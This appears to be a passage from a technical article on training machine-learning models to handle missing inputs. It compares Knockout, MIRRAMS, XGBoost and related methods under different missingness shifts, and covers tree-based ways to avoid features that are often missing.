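Knockout did not lower AUC when all three scans were present. With only ADC, however, its AUC was 0.056 below that of a model trained on ADC alone, and it also did worse than the network that had never trained with a missing scan. One network for all patterns of missing scans can therefore do worse than a separate model for a given pattern, and hospitals that often have only an ADC scan should train a separate model for that case.

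With only T2 available, Knockout raised F1 by 0.207 but AUC by only 0.007. It ranked patients hardly any better than the ordinary network, so most of the F1 gain must come from where the scores fell relative to the cut-off for a positive result. As with LightGBM on the electricity data, a new cut-off for patients with only T2 might give much of the same benefit without retraining.

Some inputs are certain to be missing at prediction time. CIFAR-10H, a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from many people, records who labelled each image and how long they took. This information helps a network recognise unreliable labels in training but doesn't exist for a new photograph. In a test where about 65% of the training labels were wrong, a network that ignored this information scored 51.1%. A network trained with it and given its mean value at prediction time scored 55.2%, and Knockout, which deleted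 it half the time during training, scored 57.4%. On another version of CIFAR-10 with less detailed records, Knockout scored 84.7%, while SOP, a method designed for wrong labels that doesn't use such records, scored 85.0%.

### When the losses differ from those in training

Lee, Kang and Kim (2025), in *MIRRAMS*, tested what happens when the share of missing values changes after training. They removed 0%, 15% or 30% of the values from the training data of ten tabular datasets, and independently chose one of the same three levels for the test data. They also propose a training method, MIRRAMS, which deletes a further 20% of the values at random and combines three losses:

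- the ordinary loss on the training data as they are;
- the same loss after the extra deletions;
- a penalty when the extra deletions change a prediction that the network made with at least 95% confidence.

The table gives the average area under the ROC curve, out of 100, when the chance that a value is missing depends only on observed values. SAINT is a neural network for tabular data.

| Missing in training | Missing in test | XGBoost | CatBoost | SAINT | MIRRAMS |
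|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 91.2 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 91.9 |
| 0% | 15% | 82.3 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 89.3 |
| 0% | 30% | 75.3 | 84.0 | 82.4 | 87.6 |
| 15% | 0% | 90.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 90.1 |
| 15% | 15% | 88.6 | 86.9 | 88.0 | 89.0 |
| 15% | 30% | 86.3 | 84.3 | 85.9 | 87.5 |
| 30% | 0% | 89.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| 30% | 15% | 88.1 | 87.0 | 87.6 | 88.5 |
| 30% | 30% | 86.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 87.1 |

XGBoost benefited most from training with missing values. Trained on complete data, it lost almost 16 points when 30% of the test values were missing. With 15% of the training values missing, it scored 11 points higher on the same test but 0.9 points lower on complete test data. Raising the share of missing training values to 30% brought no further benefit. A plausible reason is that XGBoost learns its default branches from missing values in the training data, and a moderate number of them is enough.

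Input dropout would probably lower performance on complete data less than the deletions in these experiments did. The experiments removed training values permanently, whereas input dropout hides a value in one step and restores it in another. MIRRAMS also hides values temporarily, and its extra deletions raised performance on complete data. It scored 91.9 with all three losses, 90.8 without the loss on masked inputs and 91.4 without the consistency penalty.

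MIRRAMS had the best average results under nearly every kind of shift, though Lee and colleagues conclude that it beat the other methods under all of them. XGBoost was slightly ahead when 15% of the training values and none of the test values were missing. The largest margin, 12 points, was between MIRRAMS trained with missing values and XGBoost trained without them. On the same test, MIRRAMS beat XGBoost trained with 15% of the values missing by only 1.3 points. Developers who already use boosted trees may get most of the benefit by deleting some of their training values at random.

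The reason values were missing had little effect on MIRRAMS's score. After training on complete data with random deletions, it scored 87.9 on test data where 30% of the values were missing for reasons that depended partly on the missing values themselves, about the same as the 87.6 in the table.

Losing many features at once, or the same feature from every input, is a harder test. Lee and colleagues argue that random deletion covers every pattern of missing features that could occur later, because each has some chance of appearing in training. But that chance can be tiny. With 20 features and a deletion rate of 20%, only about one training input in 400 lacks half or more of its features. A higher rate would produce more of these inputs, but Lee and colleagues found that performance declined when the rate was too high. Their tests also scatter the missing values across the table and remove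 at most 30% of them, so they don't measure the effect of losing an entire column or most of the features.

The benefit of training with missing inputs can also be lost if the replacement value changes. In the three-feature example, the weights trained with $q = 0.5$ score 90% when feature 2 becomes zero, the highest accuracy possible. If feature 2 is instead stuck at +1, they score 85%, while the weights from ordinary training still score 90% because feature 2 never decides their predictions. But when feature 1 is stuck at +1, the weights trained with $q = 0.5$ score 80% and the ordinary ones 50%. Training with zeros therefore protects unevenly against stuck sensors, and developers who expect such faults should include stuck values in training too.

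### Avoiding features that are often missing

A classifier can also be penalized during training for relying on features that are often missing, as Stempfle and colleagues propose in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025). For a decision tree, the penalty can be the share of cases in which it has to test a missing feature. For a linear model, it can be the size of each weight multiplied by how often that feature is missing.

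The three-feature example shows why trees suit this approach better than linear models. Suppose feature 3 is missing at random for half the people. A tree that tests feature 3 first will find it missing half the time. Another tree can, as in data minimisation, use feature 3 only for the 26% of people whose first two features disagree, so it finds the feature missing for only 13% of people. Both trees compute the same majority vote and have the same clean accuracy of 92.8%. A linear model has no order of tests, so it needs feature 3 every time unless that feature's weight is zero, and setting it to zero reduces clean accuracy to 90%.

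Reordering the tests does not add information. If both trees replace the missing input with the same value, they make the same predictions. Reordering helps when no good replacement value is available and the software gives no prediction, as happens with PREDICT v3. The first tree would then give no prediction for half of all patients, and the second for only 13%.
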